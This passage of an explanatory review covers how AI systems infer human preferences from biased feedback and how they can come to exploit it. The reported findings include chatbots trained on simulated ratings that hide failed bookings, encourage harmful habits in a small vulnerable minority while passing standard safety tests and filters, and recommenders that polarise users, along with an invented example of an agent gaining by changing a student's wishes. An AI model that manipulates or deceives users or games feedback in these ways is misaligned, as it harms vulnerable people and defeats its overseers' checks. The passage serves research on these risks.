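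Such a user can fall into a *confirmation trap*, in which she picks the same inferior arm in every round and perceives every outcome as a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. After *n* perceived successes, her chance of noticing a failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p*. Her chance of trying another arm also shrinks faster than 1/*n*, provided she initially thinks it unlikely enough that any other arm succeeds almost every time. The sum of these chances over infinitely many rounds is finite, so there is some chance that she never escapes. Her expected losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An unbiased user's losses grow only logarithmically, because she makes mistakes less and less often.

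In a simulation with four arms, the biased user lost 17 times as much as the unbiased one over 1,000 rounds. Of 4,000 simulated users, 1,824 got stuck on an arm that worked 50% of the time, although another worked 80%. They had started with a strong preference for the worse arm. The bias was also severe, and Biechy and colleagues did not fit it to data from people. These users got stuck with every option available to them, unlike the person in the assistive bandit described earlier, who could get stuck because the robot withheld an option.

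Biechy and colleagues prove that choices cannot reveal a static bias, but they leave open whether choices alone could reveal a confirmation bias. Their two theorems together therefore do not show that confirmation bias traps people invisibly.

### What deliberate failures can reveal

They do prove that an experimenter can expose confirmation bias by intervening. The experimenter chooses an arm in which the user is already confident and makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user loses confidence in the arm and switches to another, while a user with a strong confirmation bias perceives most of the failures as successes and chooses it again. If the user was confident enough at the start, then after enough forced failures her next choice reveals which kind she is, with as small an error as the experimenter wants.

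In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly, while the worst-case guarantee requires 260. A gentler version let users choose freely and made the arm fail whenever they picked it. This took 27 rounds but gave unbiased users fewer forced failures, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1. These figures apply to users who almost never notice a failure in an arm they trust. When simulated users began by noticing about 11% of such failures, the version that forced their choices needed about 24 rounds to classify 95% of them correctly, and the gentler version still had not done so after 600.

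Forced failures may reveal nothing about a static bias. Suppose a student overlooks half of her successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (*u* = 0.5, *v* = 0). If solutions really work 40% of the time and hints 80%, she behaves just like an unbiased student for whom the rates are 20% and 40%. Both students recognise every forced failure, so no number of forced failures would distinguish them. Forced successes would, because the biased student would overlook half of them, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only forced failures.

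Forced failures separate the two students in the table because *v* is 0.5. After ten failed full solutions in a row, the unbiased student would estimate that solutions succeed about 8% of the time. The biased student would typically think that five of the ten had worked, and would estimate about 50%. The paper doesn't calculate how many failures it would take to tell students apart in such cases.

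Even 16 forced failures would be a serious imposition on a real student, because the study assistant would have to give her useless explanations on purpose, perhaps in the week before an exam. If 100 of 1,000 students have the bias and the test is right 95% of the time for both groups, it would correctly flag 95 students and wrongly flag 45. At the simulated rates, the 900 unbiased students would receive about 8,600 to 14,500 useless answers in total. Some would stop trusting the assistant, and the developers might mistake their annoyance for a change of belief.

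Biechy and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes studies in which people consent and can check the evidence against their beliefs, with randomised controls to separate changes of belief from tiredness or distrust. They note that a person who keeps a belief may be right, and that detecting a bias does not correct it.

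### Evidence that can break a tie

A short quiz would often be a better test than a fake failure. If the developers saw that the biased student could do only 20% of the exercises that followed a full solution, they could rule out the possibility that solutions work 60% of the time. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who could see the true outcomes learned which users were biased. Quizzes take up students' time, but they don't deceive anyone, and an accurate mark may correct the student's mistake. However, a quiz measures only what she can do, so the developers couldn't tell from a low mark whether she wanted to learn in the first place.

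The developers could ask the student whether solutions help her. If she says they nearly always do, but fails the quizzes that follow them, she is probably misjudging her progress. But answering a question is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about how accurately people describe themselves. If researchers ask people what they want and misunderstand the biases in their answers, they have no independent record of true preferences that would expose the mistake. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulated people partly for this reason. The worry is realistic, since Glickman and Sharot's participants misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them.

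Physical signals may also help. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) mentions gestures and facial expressions as sources of feedback. Eye tracking could show whether a student reads an explanation or skips to the answer, which is some evidence of what she wants. A frown is harder to interpret, since it could mean confusion or concentration.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which information about a person's thinking would show what she wants. Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite motives lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by seeing which calculation she made, or by watching what she does when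 she knows Bob's cards. With a real person, the observer would first have to know which brain activity stands for which thought, and in practice we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's actions.

Language models might supply some of those assumptions, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a robot told to clean up a room containing a house of cards. She once worried that a robot would not realise that the person wants to keep the house of cards, but a model such as Gemini can now identify this preference. Turning this knowledge into a training target is difficult. In one of her examples, a model asked to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy, but it accepted the plan when asked only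 for a yes or no. Newer models may be more consistent, but developers would still need a way to check their judgements about a particular student.

### How accurate must a model of the person be?

Many methods for inferring rewards assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often and their mistakes are random. Chan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Human irrationality* on simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. They found that treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. For example, a student who wants good exam results but looks only one evening ahead will keep asking for solutions. A model that assumes she plans for the whole term will infer, with more confidence every evening, that she doesn't care about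 the exam. Dragan points out that tracking uncertainty about the reward does not solve this problem, because systematic bias in the feedback still leads to wrong conclusions.

In many of the simulations, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength was still much better than the standard model. Biases can even make people's preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about them. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not they cared a lot about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify their preferences, while the far-sighted drivers' behaviour provided almost none.

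*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, as in steering. However close the model is required to be to the person, and whatever data is available, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible value. But the example is contrived, because this person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

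Their positive result excludes such cases. Let *θ* be the numbers that describe the person's reward, and let *D* be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. If both the person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, with a constant *c*, the expected squared error in *θ* is at most 2*D*/*c*, so halving *D* halves this limit.

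Log-concavity means roughly that if an action becomes less likely as some desire grows, it doesn't become more likely again as the desire grows further. Students could easily break this rule. A student who doesn't care about learning might ask for full solutions, one who cares a little might ask for hints, and one who cares a great deal might ask for full solutions to check her own work. Frequent requests for solutions would then fit either very low or very high motivation.

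Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers made the model more like the players, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the model only had to infer one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers already knew the right answer.

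The developers of the study assistant don't know the person's true reward, so they can't calculate *D*, which compares the person with the model at that reward. They can check only how well the model fits behaviour at the reward they have inferred. This check can be misleading: in the table, a model that treats the biased student as unbiased predicts her choices perfectly but is wrong about how much she learns. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, so their limit does not cover cases like hers.

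People's biases can also change while they use a system. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of people should be personal, depend on context and change over time, whereas most models of people used in reinforcement learning are static. Their paper is a call for research and includes no experiments, but change over time matters when an assistant learns from the same student all year. She might check her answers in September but stop in May because the assistant's explanations always sound convincing. A measurement of her bias from the autumn would then be out of date by the exams.

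If a user asks an assistant for hints in September and for solutions in May, the assistant may have changed what she wants, or it may have led her to act against wishes she still has. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the same behaviour, because a person's policy includes what they do when someone manipulates them. An agent that is uncertain between the explanations may even gain by causing the change. In an invented example, giving her hints is worth 10 by her September wishes. Pushing her towards solutions is worth 9.5 by those wishes, but 50 if her new wishes are genuine. An agent that gives the new wishes only a 5% chance of being genuine expects 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 9.5, or about 11.5, from pushing her, so it chooses that over the 10 from giving hints.

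## Do agents learn to exploit the people who train them?

The agent in the last example gained by considering what a student might come to want. Training can produce the same behaviour without that calculation, because it keeps whatever policy scores best. A reply can score well because it helps, but also because it exploits a person's weaknesses or because the developers' model of people is wrong. Researchers have produced harmful policies this way many times in simulation, but there is much less evidence from real users.

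### Why optimisation makes forecasting errors worse

Suppose the developers of the study assistant have a model that predicts how many students will approve of each kind of reply. Every kind would actually get 60% approval. The model's predictions are right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developers choose the reply with the highest predicted approval, they will almost certainly choose one that the model overrates. The highest prediction averages 68% among 10 kinds of reply, 73% among 100, and 79% among 10,000. Real approval stays at 60%, so comparing more replies makes the prediction for the chosen one less accurate on average, even though the model has not changed.

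The errors here are random, and the chosen reply does no harm, but systematic errors are more dangerous. For example, if a simulated student never notices a wrong explanation, the search will favour wrong explanations whenever they are easier to make convincing than correct ones.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies this argument to reward models, which developers train on people's judgements and then use to score an agent. The paper argues that the policy that scores highest on such a model will "inevitably find and exploit" the model's inaccuracies.

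"Inevitably" seems too strong for the policies developers actually train. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent trained against an imitation of human players in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked could also coordinate with real people. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also worked on real people, though less well than in simulation. Both experiments offered few possible actions, so there were fewer errors to exploit than in an open conversation.

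*LOGIGEN* (2026) found the problem in agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. The user was a language model, and the researchers varied its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low temperature, the agent's training reward stayed high while its performance with a different simulated user got worse. An agent trained at a higher temperature earned less reward in training but eventually did better with the other user. A developer who compared only the training rewards would have kept the worse agent. The final test also used a language model as the user, so it does not show how either agent would do with people.

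### Drift and influence

People can change in response to an agent even if the agent gains nothing from the change, which is called *drift*. In the reliance example, the one-step assistant causes drift when it gives full answers to a student who already likes them, because her growing reliance plays no part in its choice. The far-sighted assistant gives her the same answers partly because her reliance will raise its later reward, so the change is *influence that raises reward*. The developers would see the same answers and the same growing reliance in both cases. They could tell the cases apart if they stopped rewarding later approval, since only the far-sighted assistant would then have less reason to increase her reliance.

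*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. The term covers both drift and influence that raises reward. The paper's main example is a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by changing users' interests, as in performative prediction, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. Some shifts are intended and beneficial, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts.

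Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Developers can hide an incentive by scoring each action only on its immediate result, as the study assistant's weekly retraining does.

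People can still change when the incentive to change them is hidden from the agent. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive over rewarding the agent for keeping people as they are, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### How the learning algorithm can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find out which algorithms keep an incentive hidden. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

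| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation is a warning sign because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future situation. A recommender that did this could be changing its users.

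A standard one-step algorithm almost always passed. Without changing the reward, the researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. It periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the settings that control how they learn. Many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round tended to score well when the algorithm compared them, so it copied them.

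Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw a reward of 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated and −0.5 for defecting after it had defected. This could make cooperation look about as good as defection, even though the agent was supposed to ignore the future.

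In another test, a system only had to predict two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step. Systems almost never learned this trick in ordinary training, but they often did in population-based training with many learners.

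In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and it changed the mix of users faster, usually until only one type remained. It caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender was more than about 60% accurate, so a test on an early, less accurate version could miss the effect. The researchers wrote the rules for how users change, so the simulation shows how an algorithm can use such changes but not how readily real readers change.

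The study assistant's developers could create this kind of selection themselves. Suppose they give different versions to separate groups of students for a term and keep the version with the highest approval in the last week. Each version learns only from immediate ratings, but the comparison would favor a version that has made its students more reliant, such as the one that gives full answers in the reliance example.

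Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change the first one causes. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the ordinary level in most of the small tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in the news recommender.

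### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that plan ahead. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement. In their causal diagram, one path runs from a recommendation to a click and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, and from there to later clicks and rewards. They call tampering *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward through this second path, but the recommender will not necessarily learn to do so.

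They compare a recommender's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change the user's preferences. The recommender *exploits* tampering if the two policies ever make different recommendations in the same situation. This test separates drift from influence that raises reward, since drift alone would leave the policy the same.

The comparison is hard to make in practice. Nobody can make real users unchangeable, so the developers would need a simulator. They would also have to compare many training runs, because two runs can produce different policies by chance. The definition is broader than its name suggests. For example, a recommender would count as exploiting tampering if it avoided repeating itself because repetition would put users off the topic.

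Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One user, for example, at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies a pattern reported in research on social media.

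A recommender trained by Q-learning first identified which side a user was on. It then showed the user mostly articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks, before switching to articles from the user's own side for the second half of the session. If recommendations had no effect on users, showing the opposing articles would only have lost clicks. The recommender also did this with partisan users who were not in its training, but not with centrist users, because it could not polarise them.

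A simple policy that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most popular source earned a reward similar to the recommender's. Tampering therefore added little reward, yet the recommender learned it every time the researchers retrained it. Their algorithm is guaranteed to approach the highest-scoring policy, however small its advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform and that they did not test the deep Q-learning that large recommenders use.

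### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

User feedback is cheap and plentiful and, as *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) notes, may represent users better than feedback from paid annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot might learn from it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

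1. The chatbot talked to simulated users in thousands of invented situations.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

They used four kinds of conversation, each one or two replies long.

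| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Feels drawn to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To make the user more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

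At first the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all the situations, though it did less well in some that involved advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

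They call this *feedback gaming*. It differs from user tampering because the chatbot mostly exploits weaknesses in how people give ratings and does not have to change their lasting preferences. For example, a user who believes that a booking succeeded will rate the chatbot highly. Feedback gaming therefore does not need a long planning horizon. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm.

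The researchers also asked some of the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying, a step that training had not included. The chatbots consistently wrote justifications for the harmful reply, usually that it was good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so these justifications are weak evidence that the chatbots intended to manipulate anyone. Developers also could not rely on the written reasoning to reveal the problem.

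### Harm to a small minority

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-style talk, since many people would prefer an honest answer, so they divided the users into two groups. One group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, and notes shown to the chatbot described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group rewarded sound advice, and the notes described them as independent.

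Even when only 2% of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy gets the highest reward because it gives each group what that group rates highly. It is also hard to detect, because even if the chatbot harmed every vulnerable user, the overall rate of harm would be only 2%. If developers read 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 13% chance that none involves a vulnerable user.

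Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on the trained chatbots, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The notes gave the chatbot an unusually clear cue about which users were vulnerable. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward from a vulnerable user as it loses with anyone else. The reply then increases expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the cue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users. Notes that call someone gullible can easily be that informative, but a student's homework questions might not be.

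Other versions of the experiment show how much the cue matters. Half the users in these versions were vulnerable, so a much weaker cue was enough. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned to use it faster than it had learned to use notes about gullibility. When there were no notes and the two groups wrote similar first messages, it struggled to tell them apart after one message but could after two. When the first messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes also harmed people whose ratings would have discouraged the behaviour.

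### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. The harm fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. In therapy-style conversations, adding them improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests without reducing the harmful behaviour, so developers who relied on those tests could have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

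The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round. They compared four versions of this filter, which used a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, or the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

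A filter can also shift a chatbot from one harmful behaviour to another. In the booking conversations, the chatbot trained with filtering stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of making them. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions stated that users could not see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Because the filter detects harm imperfectly, training favoured the harmful replies it missed.

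In therapy-style talk and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that the filter accepted. So even if a filter judges most individual conversations well, training can still produce a harmful policy.

### How much of this applies to real people?

The main limit of these experiments is that they used simulated users. Some situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold if even a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, because the chatbot can learn to single them out.

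Some real users reward harmful replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. But that user wanted the harmful output, and one conversation does not show how common such feedback is. Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings from far more people and found that some potentially disempowering conversations get more approval than average. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply, so the data do not show that the troubling part caused the approval.

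The closest test with real people that Williams and colleagues describe is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. It found that training on human feedback can lead a language model to mislead paid annotators into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. The result shows that real people's mistakes can shape a model's behavior, although the stakes were low. Annotators should also be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its replies and so cannot tailor them to that person's weaknesses.

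Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That training may have contributed, but companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable people however their developers train them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update involved real ratings and real users, but the company did not report whether the model flattered particular groups more.

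Newer work does not necessarily test agents with real people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents with learned user simulators and tests them on a panel of nine other simulated users. It states that transfer to people remains untested and that simulators from different model families may share biases. If they do, an agent could succeed with all nine by exploiting a shared mistake. The paper also warns that a higher reward does not guarantee that users benefit, particularly when the agent's task is to persuade them.

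A real trial would need to repeat the training many times with people's own ratings. Williams and colleagues describe this as costly and possibly unethical in the situations they studied. The developers of the study assistant could run a milder version by letting consenting students rate hints and full solutions, retraining on the ratings, and testing whether the assistant begins to respond differently to students who rarely check their work.

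### Can a model drift under harmless feedback?

A model can also become more harmful without being rewarded for harmful behaviour. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from the text of users' comments instead of from scores. The model answers a request, and a user comments on the answer. The model then calculates how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had seen the comment beforehand. Training moves the model's ordinary behaviour towards those probabilities, and the process repeats with the updated model.

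The researchers used this method on Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, with 20 harmful requests that it initially handled safely. The user was another language model, instructed to accept refusals and respond positively. It praised the first refusals and did not pressure Qwen3 to comply. Even so, in a separate test, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 complied with rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In a variant where the user's comment came before the answer, the share reached 64%.

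The model drifted towards compliance, although nothing in the training objective favoured it and the users' instructions stayed the same throughout. The effect may not have depended on the comments being praise. When the researchers replaced the user with the word "Excellent", compliance reached 97% in the variant where the comment comes first. "I like owls" also caused a large increase, but "Do not help with my request" did not. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that an unrelated or friendly comment slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change until the model no longer begins with a refusal.

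The researchers reported each model at the stage of training where it did worst on a separate set of safety questions, so the figures show how far the drift can go, not how far it typically goes. Harmless requests could cause the drift only when the researchers used a special method to select them, not when they chose them at random. Ordinary homework questions are probably more like the random requests. But some students will also ask the study assistant for things it should refuse, and the drift still occurred when Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed random harmless requests with the harmful ones.

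## How well do simulations predict real users and real deployments?

Most experiments in which agents learned to exploit feedback used simulated users, so their results apply to real users only if the simulated users behave like them. Developers who test an agent before release face the same problem and can choose between two kinds of simulation.

A *user simulator* is a program, today usually a language model, that writes the user's messages in place of a person and sometimes rates the agent as well. Developers use it to estimate how well an agent will do with people. *Deployment simulation* takes real people's conversations with an older model and has the new model write only the last reply. Developers use it to forecast how often the new model's replies will contain something unwanted, such as an invented fact.

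### What a user simulator has to get right

*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) treats simulation as a prediction problem in which the simulator has to produce a user's next action, given the user, the task, the system and everything that has happened so far. The simulator's behaviour should match what researchers observe in real users (*validity*). It should also vary as people do, instead of always acting like the average user, and be *adaptable*, so that its knowledge, preferences and habits change as it uses the system.

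Adaptability matters most for the human feedback loop. A simulated student might match real students perfectly in September, but if it never learns or becomes dependent, it cannot show how a year with the study assistant would affect them. The main comparisons of simulators with people test validity within single conversations, and none tests adaptability.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

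The largest comparison uses τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. Each of its 165 tasks gives a customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent must achieve it by searching and editing a database while following the company's rules. Normally a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models in that role, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

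The index of how closely a simulator resembles people is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at a time, how the user handles clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each of these four combines several measurements. A measurement that is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people scores 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*), which is 100 when the two are equal. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6.

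For the fifth score, which compares outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level. The sixth score compares ratings from a survey about the conversation, with questions on efficiency, how human the agent seemed and whether the user would use it again.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so 92.7 is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

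| Score | Best simulator | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

An index of 76 does not mean that the simulator predicts people correctly 76% of the time. About two-thirds of its shortfall comes from style and ratings, and only about 4% from task outcomes. It may therefore be a fair substitute for people when testing whether bookings succeed, but a poor one for predicting how users will rate the agent. That weakness matters for the study assistant because its reward is the users' ratings. The behaviour scores also compare group averages, so a simulator could do well on them even if its simulated users were all alike.

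Zhou and colleagues describe a gap on each of the four kinds of behaviour:

- **Style.** Simulators are wordier and more uniformly polite than people. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote and 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote.
- **Information.** Simulators give too many details at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, order numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.
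- **Clarification.** Some simulators hedge too much and others too little. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM-8B did so in 3.0%.
- **Errors.** People were more likely to accuse the agent or complain. Simulators more often changed their approach politely, in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages compared with 8.4% of people's.

The last of these is the least certain because the researchers counted such words in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent.

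A more capable language model is not reliably a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found no dependable link between a model's general ability and its index outside OpenAI's GPT series. When they told GPT-5-mini how people behave and tested it on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its task outcomes matched people's less closely. This was a small first attempt, and a better prompt might work.

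*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks closer to the study assistant's. It compares 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a new skill with 1,856 in which language models played the user. People mostly worked step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in engagement, in how they gave feedback and in how aware they were of the assistant's false statements. They were similar in whether they explored one topic deeply or many topics briefly, and in how useful the conversations were. Some of the differences may come from the assistants, since people talked to models from several companies and the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's.

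### Do these differences change the result of a test?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one. The researchers call simulated users an "easy mode" because the agent gets every detail at the start and never has to deal with an impatient customer who leaves half of them out. Its success rate fell below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate people. The researchers attribute this to those four models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

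The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 rated it as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though it gave slightly lower ratings for whether the task was complete. If developers trained the study assistant on ratings like these, they would overestimate how much students liked it. They might still choose the right version if the simulator overrated every version equally, but the study doesn't show that it would.

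τ-bench also has an automatic check, which compares the final database with the correct one. It agreed poorly with people, who considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it successful. Zhou and colleagues see this as a fault in the check, which can reject a valid solution. But some participants may simply have believed that a booking had gone through when it had not. A third of the conversations that passed the check seemed unsuccessful or only partly successful to people. Neither measure is a safe substitute for the other, and earlier audits had already found faulty tasks in this version of the test.

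An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same GPT-4o agent's success rate on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

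Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from those the agent failed in all five simulated runs to those it always completed. Simulated success therefore averaged 50%, and success with American participants averaged 45.2%. These averages are close because the errors at different levels partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. Across all levels, the average gap between the two success rates was 15.1 percentage points.

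Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. If the agent usually fails a task but occasionally succeeds, it can easily fail five times in a row, and the task would then look easier in new runs even with the same simulator. This kind of chance does not easily explain a fall from 60% to 39%, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

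### Whose behaviour does the simulator match?

The agent served some groups worse than others, and simulation understated the difference. Among American participants, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% for the African American Vernacular English speakers. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

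Among people over 55, the difference between the dialect groups grew to about 19 points (52.1% versus 33.4%), though the smaller group had only 22 people. Among adults under 35, the simulator fitted speakers of Standard American English best (a gap of 13.0 points). It fitted Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English worst (a gap of 18.9 points for each). Differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant.

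Developers who tested the study assistant only on simulated students could therefore get a roughly correct average and still mispredict how well it serves a particular class. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

### Simulators that learn from people's choices

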